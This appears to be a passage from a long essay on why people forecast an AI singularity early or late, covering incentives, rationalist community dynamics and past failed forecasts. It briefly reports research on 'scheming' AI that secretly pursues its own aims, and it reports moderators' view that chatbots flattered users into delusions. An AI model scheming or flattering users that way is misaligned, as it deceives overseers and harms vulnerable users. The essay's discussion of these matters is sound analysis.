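Critics also objected that even the slow description assumed substantial progress. In it, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. Panel members who expected less had no lower option to choose. One of the report's authors replied that "best match" covers people who expect even slower progress, but agreed that the institute should state this qualification when presenting the figures. The correction makes the 23% a poor measure of anyone's probability, but it doesn't bring the panel's views much closer to those of the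 company leaders.

Financial interest is an obvious explanation for the leaders' early dates. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes a suggestion in The Economist that people may make some of the grandest claims "with at least one eye on marketing". Selection should also be stronger for leaders than for anyone else, since few people would found a company to build AGI if they expected AGI to take a century. Leaders also see their companies' systems before the public does. Each of these causes could help explain why their dates are earlier than the panel's.

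The panel's industry members forecast much like everyone else, but this is only weak evidence against the financial explanation. Only 20 of those 76 people worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, which is too few to show much about the effect of owning shares in a leading AI company. A chief executive also has far more to gain than these employees do.

### Salaries, shares, grants and attention

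Someone who hopes AI will cure her illness benefits only if that AI arrives, but a founder who is raising money benefits as soon as investors believe it is coming, even if it never does. The founder therefore has a financial incentive to announce an early date, whether or not he wants AI for its own sake. If he repeats the date until he believes it, the incentive has also produced motivated reasoning.

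Employees with shares are in a similar position, because their value depends on what investors expect. An engineer without shares has less to gain, but her salary still depends on investors continuing to fund the work. A charity that tries to prevent AI disasters can raise money more easily if donors think one is near. Universities and think tanks can attract grants by saying that a new technology has great promise and great dangers, and that governments will need expert guidance.

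Media attention can distort the public's impression of expert opinion even if no forecaster changes their mind. Suppose ten researchers give honest dates for a singularity, and the earliest is 2028. A journalist who wants a striking headline will probably call the researcher who said 2028. Because of this selection effect, readers may mistake the earliest date for the opinion of the field.

Incentives can affect reports about the present as well as forecasts. Sarma and colleagues warn that much of the evidence on how far AI has automated AI research comes from researchers at the leading companies, who have reasons to emphasise AI's contribution. Those companies also hold the most useful data, such as internal productivity records, so outsiders can't easily check the claims. RAND isn't fully independent of the companies either, since its researchers used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic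 to do most of the drafting.

Honest users can misjudge AI even when they have no financial reason to. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are now old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but it shows that people can misjudge a technology they use every day.

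Some financial incentives favour accuracy. Sarma and colleagues treat large investments in computing as informed bets by people who will lose money if they are wrong. This makes spending better evidence of sincere belief than a speech, which costs nothing. It is weaker evidence that the belief is correct, since the football fans stayed optimistic even with $50 at stake.

People may also misread someone's priorities as a forecast. A safety researcher who gives only a 10% chance that AGI will arrive within five years might still spend all her time on that case, because an extra year of work could matter more if AGI is near than if it is decades away. An observer who saw only her work might wrongly assume she was certain and look for a motive to explain it.

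### "The AI Timelines Scam"

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a post called "The AI Timelines Scam" that social and financial pressures were pushing people towards short timelines, and that many people who believed them had been duped. To show that the pressures mattered outside a small circle, she cited a survey. According to one commenter's summary, it found that 73% of technology executives expected the singularity in less than ten years. Taylor also wanted people to discuss AI strategy openly, because secrecy prevents outsiders from checking claims.

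The blogger Scott Alexander agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic, for roughly the reasons she gave. But most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked in non-profits, and many of those she criticised were AI professors. He argued that industry's bias had little bearing on whether these people were right, unless they had taken their timelines from industry. He also objected to calling people's honest but biased reasoning a scam.

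Alexander's point about non-profits is a good answer to the claim that people believe in short timelines because they own shares. It answers the broader charge about incentives less well because, as another commenter noted, non-profits and academics also have reasons to exaggerate. They need grants, and people listen to them more when the danger seems close.

Alexander's other main objection was that Taylor had counted only the biases on one side. He compared her post to an essay that called the Democratic Party a scam by listing the reasons people might be biased in its favour, without asking whether Republicans had similar biases. He thought readers shouldn't change their minds because of her post if somebody could write an equally persuasive essay about biases towards long timelines.

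If salaries led 60% of forecasters to give dates 5 years too early, and fear of looking foolish led 30% to give dates 10 years too late, each bias would shift the average forecast by 3 years and the two would cancel out. A critic who knew only about the salaries would conclude that the average was too early. Another commenter on Taylor's post believed that the bias toward late dates was real, saying that many AI researchers remembered funding drying up after earlier promises failed and saw long timelines as more respectable.

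Taylor replied that courts don't throw out a case because a lawyer could argue the opposite, since some cases are stronger than others. She didn't think she could have written an equally compelling essay about long timelines without lying. She was right that an essay may examine one side's incentives. But to judge whether forecasts are too early or too late on balance, readers need an estimate of the pressures on both sides, which she had not given.

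Taylor also said that she would have written a very different post, or none, if she had found the technical arguments for early AGI convincing. Her case about motives therefore depends more than it first appears on her judgment of those arguments. A reader who finds them stronger than she did has less reason to think a scam explains why people believe them.

Alexander suggested a survey asking AI researchers which opinions they would feel uncomfortable expressing. The results would support Taylor if researchers mostly hid long timelines and count against her if they mostly hid short ones. The survey would have to be anonymous, and it would detect only pressures that people notice.

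Six years later, one of the commenters who had worried about AI hype wrote that the enthusiasts of 2019, whatever their incentives, had been right that people were underrating AI. The enthusiasts could be right about that and still be wrong about when AGI would arrive.

### Telling the causes apart

Knowledge is the easiest of the possible causes to test against known results. Murphy and colleagues recall a 2022 tournament in which a small group of experts expected faster AI progress than about 80 superforecasters did. By 2025 both groups had clearly expected too little progress, so the experts had been closer. 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to work on AI risk, also notes in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that AI researchers' survey forecasts have historically been too pessimistic about progress.

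The same thing nearly happened during the 2026 survey. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported a system that reached 3.1 hours.

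These results favour people with early forecasts, but someone who always says "soon" will do well when progress is fast, even without any special knowledge. Better evidence of knowledge would be insiders correctly predicting slow progress where outsiders expect it to be fast.

There are hints that experts distinguish between cases. The median expert on the 2025 panel expected self-driving vehicles to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. But experts expected drugs discovered with AI to make up only 25% of sales from newly approved drugs in 2040, while superforecasters expected 45%. A general wish for AI to succeed should have raised the experts' forecasts for both. It will be years before we know which group was right.

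In 2025 and again in 2026, the institute asked how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of past technologies, on a scale where credit cards rate 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Superforecasters earned that name mainly by predicting political events, so most of them probably have less to gain from AI than the experts do. Their move towards the experts' view is consistent with outsiders learning something insiders already knew, but they could also have been following the experts' opinions.

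Several causes can shape the same person's forecast. A boy might read about the singularity at 15, hope it is true and come to expect it by 2040. He studies computer science because of that belief, then joins an AI company, where he receives shares and sees systems that the public hasn't seen. At 35 he tells a survey that he expects AGI by 2032. Hope, selection, incentives and knowledge have all contributed to that answer, but the answer alone can't show how much each one did. To separate them, a researcher would need his earlier forecasts and evidence of what happened when one influence changed and the others stayed the same.

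Even then, the timing can mislead. If he leaves the company and moves his date to 2045, losing the incentive may have changed his forecast, or he may have left because he had already lost confidence. People who lose their jobs for unrelated reasons, such as an office closure, would provide better evidence.

| Cause | What it predicts | What would tell it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Wish | People who want AI more give earlier dates than colleagues with the same job, pay and knowledge. | A person's date moves after a change in what they want, such as a serious illness, but their dates for AI milestones that couldn't help them stay put. |
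| Selection | People expect AI early before they enter the field, and entering it doesn't change their dates. | Researchers ask students for dates before they choose careers and again years later, and find the whole gap in the first answers. |
| Incentive | People give earlier dates when an early date brings them money or attention. | The same people give later dates in anonymous surveys, or after they lose their shares or jobs for unrelated reasons. |
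| Knowledge | Insiders forecast more accurately, including when progress is slower than outsiders expect. | Outsiders who see the same evidence, but not the insiders' dates, move towards those dates, and insiders do better once the results are in. |

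## How communities of believers strengthen and distort belief

Many people who expect a singularity live, work and argue with others who expect it too. A group like this can make its members more confident in a belief without any of them learning anything new. Most of the evidence on this comes from the rationalists and from effective altruists who work on AI, especially around Berkeley, California, because they write so much about themselves.

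### Praise that feeds on itself

An idea can seem better and better simply because people keep admiring it. In *Affective Death Spirals*, Yudkowsky (2007) blamed this on the halo effect, the tendency to assume that something with one good quality has others. Someone who loves an idea uses it to explain more and more events, and each explanation feels like a confirmation, which makes them love the idea more. His example is a communist who sees the wisdom of Marx in every hamburger he buys at McDonald's and every promotion he doesn't get.

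Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear chain reaction. According to LessWrong's *affective death spiral*, an entry in the forum's glossary, the spiral starts when each nice remark leads, on average, to more than one further nice remark. Suppose each remark leads to k more. If k is below 1, the total that follows from a single remark, counting the remark itself, is:

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

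Suppose each enthusiastic remark prompts, on average, k more. If k is 0.5, one remark leads to two in total, counting itself, and the enthusiasm dies out. If k is 0.9, the total is ten. If k is 1.1, the enthusiasm keeps growing, and after 25 rounds people are making about eleven remarks for every one they made at the start. A real group would eventually get bored, and k would be very hard to measure. But the calculation shows how two groups that differ only slightly in enthusiasm at first could later differ greatly.

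In 2008 Yudkowsky described a spiral of his own. When he was young, he admired intelligence so much that he assumed a superintelligent machine would also be morally good, and he wanted one built as soon as possible. He later gave up that assumption and became one of the best-known people warning against such machines.

LessWrong notes that the same process can happen with negative beliefs. A commenter on one of the community's forums thought it was happening with AGI timelines. In the commenter's view, people who believe that AGI might come in two years and kill them find it hard to stay calm, and their fear spreads to others and comes back stronger. The commenter found it difficult to talk people in this state out of short timelines, but admitted not knowing the right timeline.

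Stuart Armstrong, who later analysed the 95 dated AI predictions, suggested breaking an admired idea into parts and judging each one separately. A believer in the singularity could ask whether machines will match people at most work, whether they will then improve themselves quickly, and whether they will cure ageing. If she gives all three nearly the same high probability, and believes the third only because the first two impress her, she may be in a spiral. Another reader fairly objected that theoretical physics is convincing only as a whole. The parts of the singularity also depend on one another, but machines could match people at most work without ever curing ageing.

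### Ten people, one source

Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI will arrive within five years. At a party she meets ten people who all expect it by then. Suppose also that a person who has thought about it carefully is twice as likely to expect AGI within five years if it will arrive by then than if it won't.

If all ten worked it out separately, her odds should double ten times, from 1:9 to 1,024:9, and she should leave the party about 99% sure. But if all ten are repeating one researcher, she has heard only one judgement, so her odds should double once, to 2:9, or about 18%.

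Most real cases lie in between. If two of the ten had checked the researcher's argument and would have rejected a bad one, she might count three judgements and arrive at about 47%. To choose a figure, she has to ask people both what their dates are and how they reached them.

Something like this may have happened in 2017. Jessica Taylor, who called short timelines a scam in a 2019 post, had been a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2015. In her 2021 memoir, *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, she recalls a conference early in 2017 where another attendee mentioned a "short timelines bug" going around. Apparently a prominent researcher was persuading people that human-level AGI was 5 to 15 years away. Leaders at MIRI and at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, came to share the belief. A survey of the community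 a month later might have counted dozens of forecasts of early AGI that all came from a few conversations.

The forecast may still turn out to be right, since its 15 years run from 2017 to 2032. The people who adopted it may also have checked the arguments. Taylor mentions one who noticed that his timelines only ever got shorter and decided to make the whole change at once. This is good reasoning if new evidence was shortening his timelines, because someone who can predict which way he will change his mind should change it now. But if his friends were shortening them, he was only adopting their view sooner.

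Some people defer because of the source's status. When Taylor doubted that AGI was near, someone told her that she must think she was better than Yudkowsky at "meta-rationality", which roughly means judging how far to trust one's own reasoning. Taylor adds that Yudkowsky would strongly disagree with this way of settling a question. Anna Salamon, who ran CFAR, saw newcomers defer in a similar way about their own careers. In *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles* (2020), she writes that some decide that, because AI risk is so important, they should pick "some random person" at a well-known organisation and assume that this person knows more about their career than they do.

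Deferring to others is often sensible, and most people do it when they see a doctor, who has treated many patients before. There is less reason to defer to someone's prediction of a singularity, because nobody has a record of predicting singularities correctly.

### The price of disagreeing

People can also agree because disagreeing would have consequences they want to avoid. Taylor writes that MIRI became secretive as AI timelines shortened. Staff told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, in case the answer was a secret project. People also discouraged her from publishing a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, arguing that a real conversation about it among rationalists would make AI come sooner.

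This reasoning makes sense to someone who already believes that AGI is close and dangerous, but it discourages the conversation most likely to show that AGI isn't close. A group that follows this reasoning can stay wrong for a long time even if every member is honest.

A colleague who had worked at MIRI for almost the same period agreed with much of this. He wrote that the leaders had moved sharply towards short timelines and had repeatedly tried to persuade Taylor and others. He thought they were sincere, and that a team does better if everyone takes the possibility seriously. He also remembered some secrecy, but no rule against knowing roughly what other people were doing. Nate Soares, who led MIRI, said the colleague's account more or less matched his own memory. He believed Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered but had misunderstood some conversations. For example, he said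 he had described a plan to use AI to design a way of uploading a human mind. He meant it as his best concrete idea for humanity, without much confidence in it, but she took it as something "we" must do.

Both sides agree that leaders pressed the staff to accept short timelines, though they disagree about how far the secrecy went. Taylor also says that saying no was hard because most of her social life was inside the community, she shared a house with a friend from it, and she feared that people would call her crazy. A person in that position who changes her mind about AGI may have to explain herself both to her colleagues and to the people she lives with.

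When doubters keep quiet, other people underestimate how common doubt is. Suppose seven people in an office of ten doubt that AGI will arrive within ten years, but five of the seven don't say so. A new colleague will hear three believers and two doubters and conclude that most of the office expects AGI soon. If he has doubts too, he has a reason to keep them to himself.

### Cut off from outside critics

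Outsiders don't face these consequences, so a group that listens to them has some protection. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how AI safety researchers came to do much of their work without outsiders. They have their own training programmes, funders and places to publish. The largest funder linked to effective altruism, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, as Transformer discloses. Many of the researchers live in the same few cities, and some mostly live with, date and talk to one another.

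Researchers had understandable reasons for skipping academic review. Until recently, most academics dismissed the field as fringe. Review is also slow, and even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. Someone who expects AGI within two years won't want to wait that long, so a short timeline gives people a reason to skip the checks that might have found a mistake in it.

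David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual academic venues. A common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. Language researchers outside the community complain that newcomers who study the inner workings of AI models keep reinventing existing methods.

Transformer also quotes a team of critics who compared research on "scheming" AI, which secretly pursues its own aims, with research on ape language fifty years ago. They worried that people who are sincerely afraid of AI will read too much into its behaviour, as the earlier researchers had with apes. A small, overlapping group of authors, who had already argued that AGI could be near, wrote most of the papers on scheming. The critics still took the risk seriously and wanted more rigorous tests for it.

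Hopeful groups also shut out critics. The Reddit forum r/accelerate presents itself as a home for people who look forward to the singularity and are tired of forums full of AI's opponents. In June 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that the forum's moderators had banned more than 100 users who believed they had made an incredible discovery, or had created or become a god. The moderators thought chatbots were flattering these users and feeding their delusions. If so, a person can now enter a spiral of praise without a group, because a chatbot can supply the praise. The bans also show that a forum that turns away critics can still object to its own most extreme believers. However, the moderators' impressions are poor evidence of how common such delusions are.

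### Losing one's bearings

Salamon noticed that some people who were coming to take the singularity seriously felt guilty about resting and spending money. Some also lost interest in their jobs and their partners' lives, and wondered whether honesty still mattered when the whole future was at stake. She thought this change in belief was often more disruptive than losing a childhood religion. Someone who stops believing in God may wonder why she should get out of bed, because her reasons for doing so were tied to God. Atheists have reasons to get out of bed too, but it can take her some time to work out what they are.

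Salamon thought CFAR was partly to blame. She had once worked as a maths tutor, and realised after some months that she had been unconsciously training her students to act as if they understood her. She felt better when they nodded, so she learned to get them to nod, though nobody meant to deceive anyone. She called this "reality-masking" and suspected that it had happened at CFAR too.

In particular, Salamon worried about what she called the epistemic immune system, the habits that keep people from accepting nonsense. Most people dismiss claims that sound absurd, say "I don't know" when they lack good evidence, keep strange ideas away from the rest of their lives, and pursue several goals at once. These habits get in the way of thinking about AI risk, which sounds absurd, so a teacher who wants people to think about it will be tempted to weaken the habits. People without them may reach a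 true belief about AI more easily, but they will also be easier to convince of other strange ideas, including false ones. Salamon guessed that this sort of masking had been significant but not overwhelming at CFAR.

Several readers recognised Salamon's description but explained it differently. Kaj Sotala, Armstrong's co-author, had experienced most of the disruptions himself. He traced them to feelings of guilt and worthlessness, which also returned whenever a suicidal friend clung to him for help. He suspected that the community attracts people with such feelings because its methods promise control, which would make the pattern partly a selection effect. Another reader thought Salamon had the comparison backwards, because one would expect a new religious convert to feel unable to justify a cup of cocoa.

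A third reader had spent about six months at university preparing lists of 10 to 15 topics before meeting anyone, so that he could discuss the most useful ones first. Many people stopped wanting to see him. He called these problems transitional and said the overall effect on his life had been strongly positive. Nobody knows how typical these people are, because Salamon did not count cases and the respondents were self-selected.

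### A memoir and its disputed causes

In October 2017 Taylor had a psychotic episode that involved psychedelic drugs, which she had taken as part of trying to fix several psychological problems at once. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital. Taylor writes that she believed she was evil and had destroyed parts of the world, and that for several days she barely moved for fear of harming people. She saw a link with her work, because for more than a year people had encouraged her to consider that a simple act like writing a blog post could destroy the world. She asks whether it is surprising that she came to believe her own thoughts could do the same.

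She reports at least three other psychiatric hospitalisations in the immediate circle around MIRI and CFAR, but says that most people there had no such breakdown. The colleague who had overlapped with her agreed that serious mental health problems were more common in and around the two organisations than elsewhere.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, instead blamed a circle around a former head of MIRI. He wrote that most of the people affected, perhaps all, had been involved with this circle or with a group that split from it. He said the circle taught people to distrust ordinary society, including MIRI, and encouraged them to take drugs. He later added that he had spoken to the former head, who disputes this. The two agreed only that a cluster of related psychoses had occurred around 2017 in one part of the community's social network. Someone else in the discussion pointed out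 that the circle could have attracted people already at risk, in which case it would look harmful even if it had no effect.

Taylor answered Alexander in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), recalling that she and her colleagues had discussed a terrible scenario they thought unlikely but bad enough to affect their decisions. She called her delusion of creating hell a natural extension of that thinking.

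Other readers asked how often people break down in comparable places. One pointed to studies of PhD students, which found clinically significant symptoms of depression in about 24% and of anxiety in about 17%. Those studies used questionnaires, which find roughly twice as many cases of depression as clinical interviews do. The comparison also reveals little about psychosis, which is much rarer. Nobody has established how many people belonged to the circle Taylor describes.

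The cause is therefore unsettled, and drugs, an existing vulnerability and frightening ideas could all have contributed. Taylor doesn't regret choosing MIRI over Google or a university, and thinks that ordinary companies often harm their employees too. Her account of how colleagues argued about when AGI will arrive affects how much an outsider should trust their agreement, but her illness has no bearing on the date itself.

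### Small groups and violence at the edge

Some small groups within the community did much worse than the organisations Taylor worked with. Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* draws on interviews with former members. In one group, Black Lotus, people used shared frameworks, including a roleplaying game, to free themselves from social norms. The leader supposedly understood the framework best, which gave him much control over the others. One interviewee cherished his time there when the leader was absent. At Leverage Research, another Bay Area group, the harm came from the bottom up, so removing one person might not have prevented it.

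A few people on the fringes of the community have also been connected with killings. In January 2025 a US Border Patrol agent died in a shootout in Vermont. The Associated Press and other outlets reported that investigators had linked the people involved to a small group called the Zizians, and the group to six deaths in three states. Prosecutors have charged several people with murder, though the charges don't prove they are guilty.

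Those deaths are very weak evidence about typical believers. The group was a handful of people on the fringe of a community of thousands, and it had broken with the community's main organisations. Taylor describes it as a splinter group that considered CFAR corrupt, and some of its members protested at a CFAR event in 2019. The group also held radical views on other subjects, such as the treatment of animals, so it isn't clear what part its beliefs about AI played in the deaths.

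### When a date passes

Critics often assume that believers will cling to the singularity even harder if it fails to arrive. They usually cite *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. The three and their assistants secretly joined a group near Chicago whose leader, Dorothy Martin, expected a great flood on 21 December 1954 and a rescue by flying saucer. Neither came, and according to the book, the most committed members then became more convinced than before, and a group that had avoided publicity began eagerly seeking converts. *When Prophecy Fails* attributes this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict. On this account, winning converts would ease the discomfort because the belief would feel truer if more people shared it.

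In 2025 Thomas Kelly published a study of newly opened archives that contradicts the book. He found that the group had tried to win converts well before the date, and that after it passed, Martin recanted and the group soon fell apart. The observers had also interfered. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority, and the research team made up psychic messages. Kelly argues that the researchers knew their central claims were false. Whatever their motives, they helped to run the group, so their study can't show how such groups behave on their own.

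Some groups survive a failed prediction. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return in October 1844. When this did not happen, many gave up, but others decided that the date had marked an event in heaven, and some of these went on to found the Seventh-day Adventist Church. But people remember the groups that survive, so famous cases make survival look more common than it is. Believers clearly can reinterpret a failure, but there is no good evidence that failure usually makes faith stronger.

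Most AI forecasters give probabilities rather than a single date, which makes a failed forecast harder to recognise. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, a 30% chance from 2031 to 2040, and a 20% chance of coming later or never. If 2030 ends without AGI, she has to drop the first 50% and scale up the rest, which leaves a 60% chance by the end of 2040 and a 40% chance of later or never. If the 60% is spread evenly over the ten years, her median moves from 2030 to 2039.

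This follows from what she said at the start, though to a critic it may look like a prophet moving the date. The critic should be suspicious if she announces in 2031 that AGI is now certain by 2033, or that it already came and nobody noticed. She can make the change much easier for him to judge by writing down all three probabilities beforehand.

The passing of a predicted date may still harm individual believers. One effective altruist wrote in 2026 that they had heard of people who worked themselves to exhaustion, in some cases because the year in which they had expected the end had passed. The stories are second-hand, and the writer claims no expertise. If they are true, some believers burned out when their date passed rather than becoming more fervent.

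### Arguing in public

The same communities also warn and criticise themselves, which a closed sect rarely does. In *Death Spirals* (2017), a collection of his essays, Yudkowsky tells readers that groups built around "amazing shiny ideas" face particular hazards, which they will have to overcome to get the benefits. Salamon publicly criticised the workshops she ran and asked readers for advice before changing them.

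They also let critics answer back. Taylor published her memoir on LessWrong, where many of the people she was criticising would read it. In his reply, Soares worried that people might stop airing complaints if their former employer disputed them, and he asked for better ways to handle this. Transformer, though critical, describes discussions on LessWrong as detailed, quick and in good faith to a degree rare in traditional venues.

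They also publish numerical forecasts that could embarrass them if wrong, whereas Martin's followers could not have put the chance of a flood at 30%. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his published dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Observers can see what he said and when, even if they dispute his reasons.

This openness also makes the community look worse from outside. Most of the embarrassing stories about it come from its own members, who posted them under their own names. A group that hid its breakdowns and quarrels would look healthier, so a journalist who judges groups by counting published scandals will tend to rate the more honest group lower.

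Self-criticism has limits, though, because most of the people who write it still accept that AI may soon transform the world, and those who stopped believing this have often left. The critics who remain are therefore better at finding bad workshops and bad leaders than at finding a mistake in a belief that nearly everyone around them shares. The early warnings also didn't prevent everything they described. Yudkowsky wrote about affective death spirals in 2007, and ten years later someone in his own community told Taylor that she couldn't disagree with Yudkowsky about AGI without claiming to be the better thinker.

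## Judging believers and sceptics by the same standard

People can also have reasons to hope that a singularity never comes. In the paper that proposed testing machine intelligence through conversation, Turing (1950) discussed several objections to the idea that machines could think. One, which he called the "heads in the sand" objection, was that thinking machines would be dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they can't exist. Turing thought that people seldom say this so openly, but that it affects most people who consider the question, because they like to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation. He expected the feeling to be strong among intellectuals, who value thinking more than other people do. He saw no need to refute the objection and suggested that people who felt this way needed consolation instead.

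Turing answered the other objections with arguments, even when he noticed a feeling behind them. For example, Kurt Gödel and other logicians had proved results implying that any digital computer will fail to answer some questions correctly, and some people concluded that human minds are superior. Turing admitted that people get a certain feeling of superiority when a machine gives a wrong answer. But he replied that nobody had proved that human minds are free of such limits, and this reply is equally good whether or not the person objecting enjoys feeling superior.

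### Reasons to want AI to fail

Transpolitica's *Denying the Singularity*, written by an advocate of taking the singularity seriously, extends Turing's diagnosis. It holds that some critics fear machines will wipe out humanity or make it unimportant, and that others want the mind to be more than the brain because then something of them might survive death. It argues that people with these feelings will welcome the claim that AI is overhyped, that it is a technology like any other, or that somebody can always unplug it.

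Transpolitica gives no evidence about any actual critic and admits that people rarely spell out this line of thinking. Fear of death is also an odd motive to cite here, since critics use the same fear to explain why people believe in the singularity.

Sceptics can have more ordinary motives too. A translator who has trained for ten years loses her income if a machine can do her job, so she has a reason to dwell on its mistakes. A professor who has taught for decades that neural networks can't reason would have to admit that he misled his students if they can. A journalist will look gullible if he wrongly reports that AGI is near, but many others will have made the same mistake if he wrongly reports that it is far away.

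Sceptics can also be mistaken without any motive. Turing thought that most claims of the form "a machine will never do X" came from experience. A man has seen thousands of machines, each of them ugly and good for only one narrow purpose, and he concludes that machines have to be like that. Turing compared him to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. Someone who last tried a chatbot in 2023 and still judges AI by its answers is making the same mistake.

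### Which way the biases lean

Some people who expect AGI soon accept that their own community leans towards early dates, but argue that the rest of the world leans more strongly towards late ones. Most people dismiss ideas that sound strange, want to seem sober, and know little about how quickly technology has changed in the past. Funders may have a similar bias, because institutions tend to choose competent generalists to make funding decisions, and they may give too little weight to technical arguments they can't check themselves.

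This is a guess, since nobody has measured how the two sets of biases compare. The balance probably also depends on where a person works. An official who tells a finance ministry that AGI is three years away may damage his reputation, while an engineer at an AI company may damage hers by saying it is fifty years away.

Research on exponential growth gives better support for a bias towards late dates, which people can have without any motive. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria reported that people who extend a rapidly growing series of numbers by intuition guess far too low. The economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman later found that people also underestimate how quickly savings grow with compound interest, and that households with more of this bias borrowed more and saved less.

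Suppose AI can now complete software tasks that take a person one hour, and that this length doubles every four months. After four months it will be two hours. Someone who expects it to keep growing by one hour every four months will predict seven hours after two years, but it will have doubled six times by then, to 64 hours.

The opposite mistake is to assume that the doubling will continue. An infection spreads exponentially at first, then slows as fewer people are left to infect. Many AI forecasters plot trends on logarithmic charts, where exponential growth is a straight line, so they are less likely than the public to confuse doubling with adding. They can still pick the wrong rate of growth or extend the line too far.

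### What a motive proves

Dismissing a claim because of why someone believes it is the genetic fallacy, whether that person is a sceptic or a believer. A translator may collect badly machine-translated contracts because she is afraid for her job, but the translations are still bad, and her fear isn't evidence that machines translate well.

Motive matters when a listener has to rely on somebody's word. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI will arrive soon, and she asks a witness who knows the field. The witness will say "soon" 90% of the time if AGI is coming soon, and 20% of the time if it isn't. Out of 100 such cases, AGI is coming soon in 30, and the witness says so in 27 of them. He also says "soon" in 14 of the other 70. He is therefore right in 27 of the 41 cases where he says "soon", so the official should raise her credence to about 66% when she hears it.

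Now suppose the witness longs for AGI and would say "soon" 80% of the time even if AGI were not coming soon. He still says it in 27 of the 30 cases where it is true, but he also says it in 56 of the other 70. He is therefore right in 27 of the 83 cases where he says "soon", so the official's credence should rise only from 30% to 33%.

The witness's wish makes his testimony almost worthless, but it doesn't make it evidence that AGI is far away. An official who starts at 30%, thinks "he would say that, so it probably isn't true" and drops to 10% has made a mistake. She should go below 30% only if the witness is more likely to say "soon" when AGI is far away than when it is near. This could happen if, for example, a company talked about AGI mainly when its research was going badly and it needed money.

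The same calculation works for a sceptic. Suppose a witness who dreads AGI says "not soon" 90% of the time when that is true and 80% of the time when it is false. When the official hears him say "not soon", she should lower her credence that AGI is coming soon from 30% to 28%. If dread had no effect on him and he said "not soon" only 20% of the time when it was false, she should lower it to 9%.

These figures assume that wishes and fears have a very large effect. If the hopeful witness's wish only increased his rate of false alarms from 20% to 30%, the official should still raise their estimate from 30% to 56% when the witness says "soon". So a critic has to show that a believer has a motive and also estimate how much difference it makes. In most of the experiments on wishful thinking, the difference was modest.

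A motivated speaker may also leave things out. Suppose a drug company publishes three honest trials that favour its drug and withholds seven disappointing ones. A reader could check every calculation in the published trials, find no errors, and still overestimate the drug. If someone wants AGI to come soon, or never, that is a good reason to ask what evidence they haven't mentioned, but the reader has to find that evidence before it can count against the claim.

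### Early forecasts that failed

In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 Life magazine reported that Marvin Minsky, who had co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average human within three to eight years. Minsky believed the magazine had misquoted him. Neither kind of machine existed by 1985, when the later of the two deadlines passed.

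Turing was more cautious, but he also expected success too early. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits could imitate a person well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling which was the machine after five minutes of questions. By 2000 ordinary home computers had more storage than that, but nobody had written a program that could imitate a person that well.

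Some sceptical forecasts also failed. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it also had general intelligence. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a computer that could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

Bold forecasts have continued to fail. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026 and counted four of them as misses:

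- The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
- Elon Musk had expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Dario Amodei had expected AI to be writing 90% of code by 2025.
- Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

The one success was a prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The site is weak evidence because its author is unnamed and chose what they considered the loudest predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme. People could also disagree about how many agents must join a workforce before the forecast counts as correct.

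A forecast can miss its date and still be more useful than the alternatives. Todd found that AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic over 18 months, and suggests a correction based on how events they predicted within six months usually took between six and 18. Suppose a company leader says six months, a sceptic says five years, and the event happens after 15 months. The leader is wrong by nine months and the sceptic by 45, but a website that grades only bold predictions would record the leader's miss and not the sceptic's.

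### Recent forecasts that were too slow

Late in 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict AI performance on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the hardest set in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on that set. The institute had previously found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older tests, two of general knowledge and reading and one of mathematics.

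The experts' error on the programming test looks larger than it was. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so each was worth nearly seven percentage points. GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems between them. The experts' forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, so they were off by about three.

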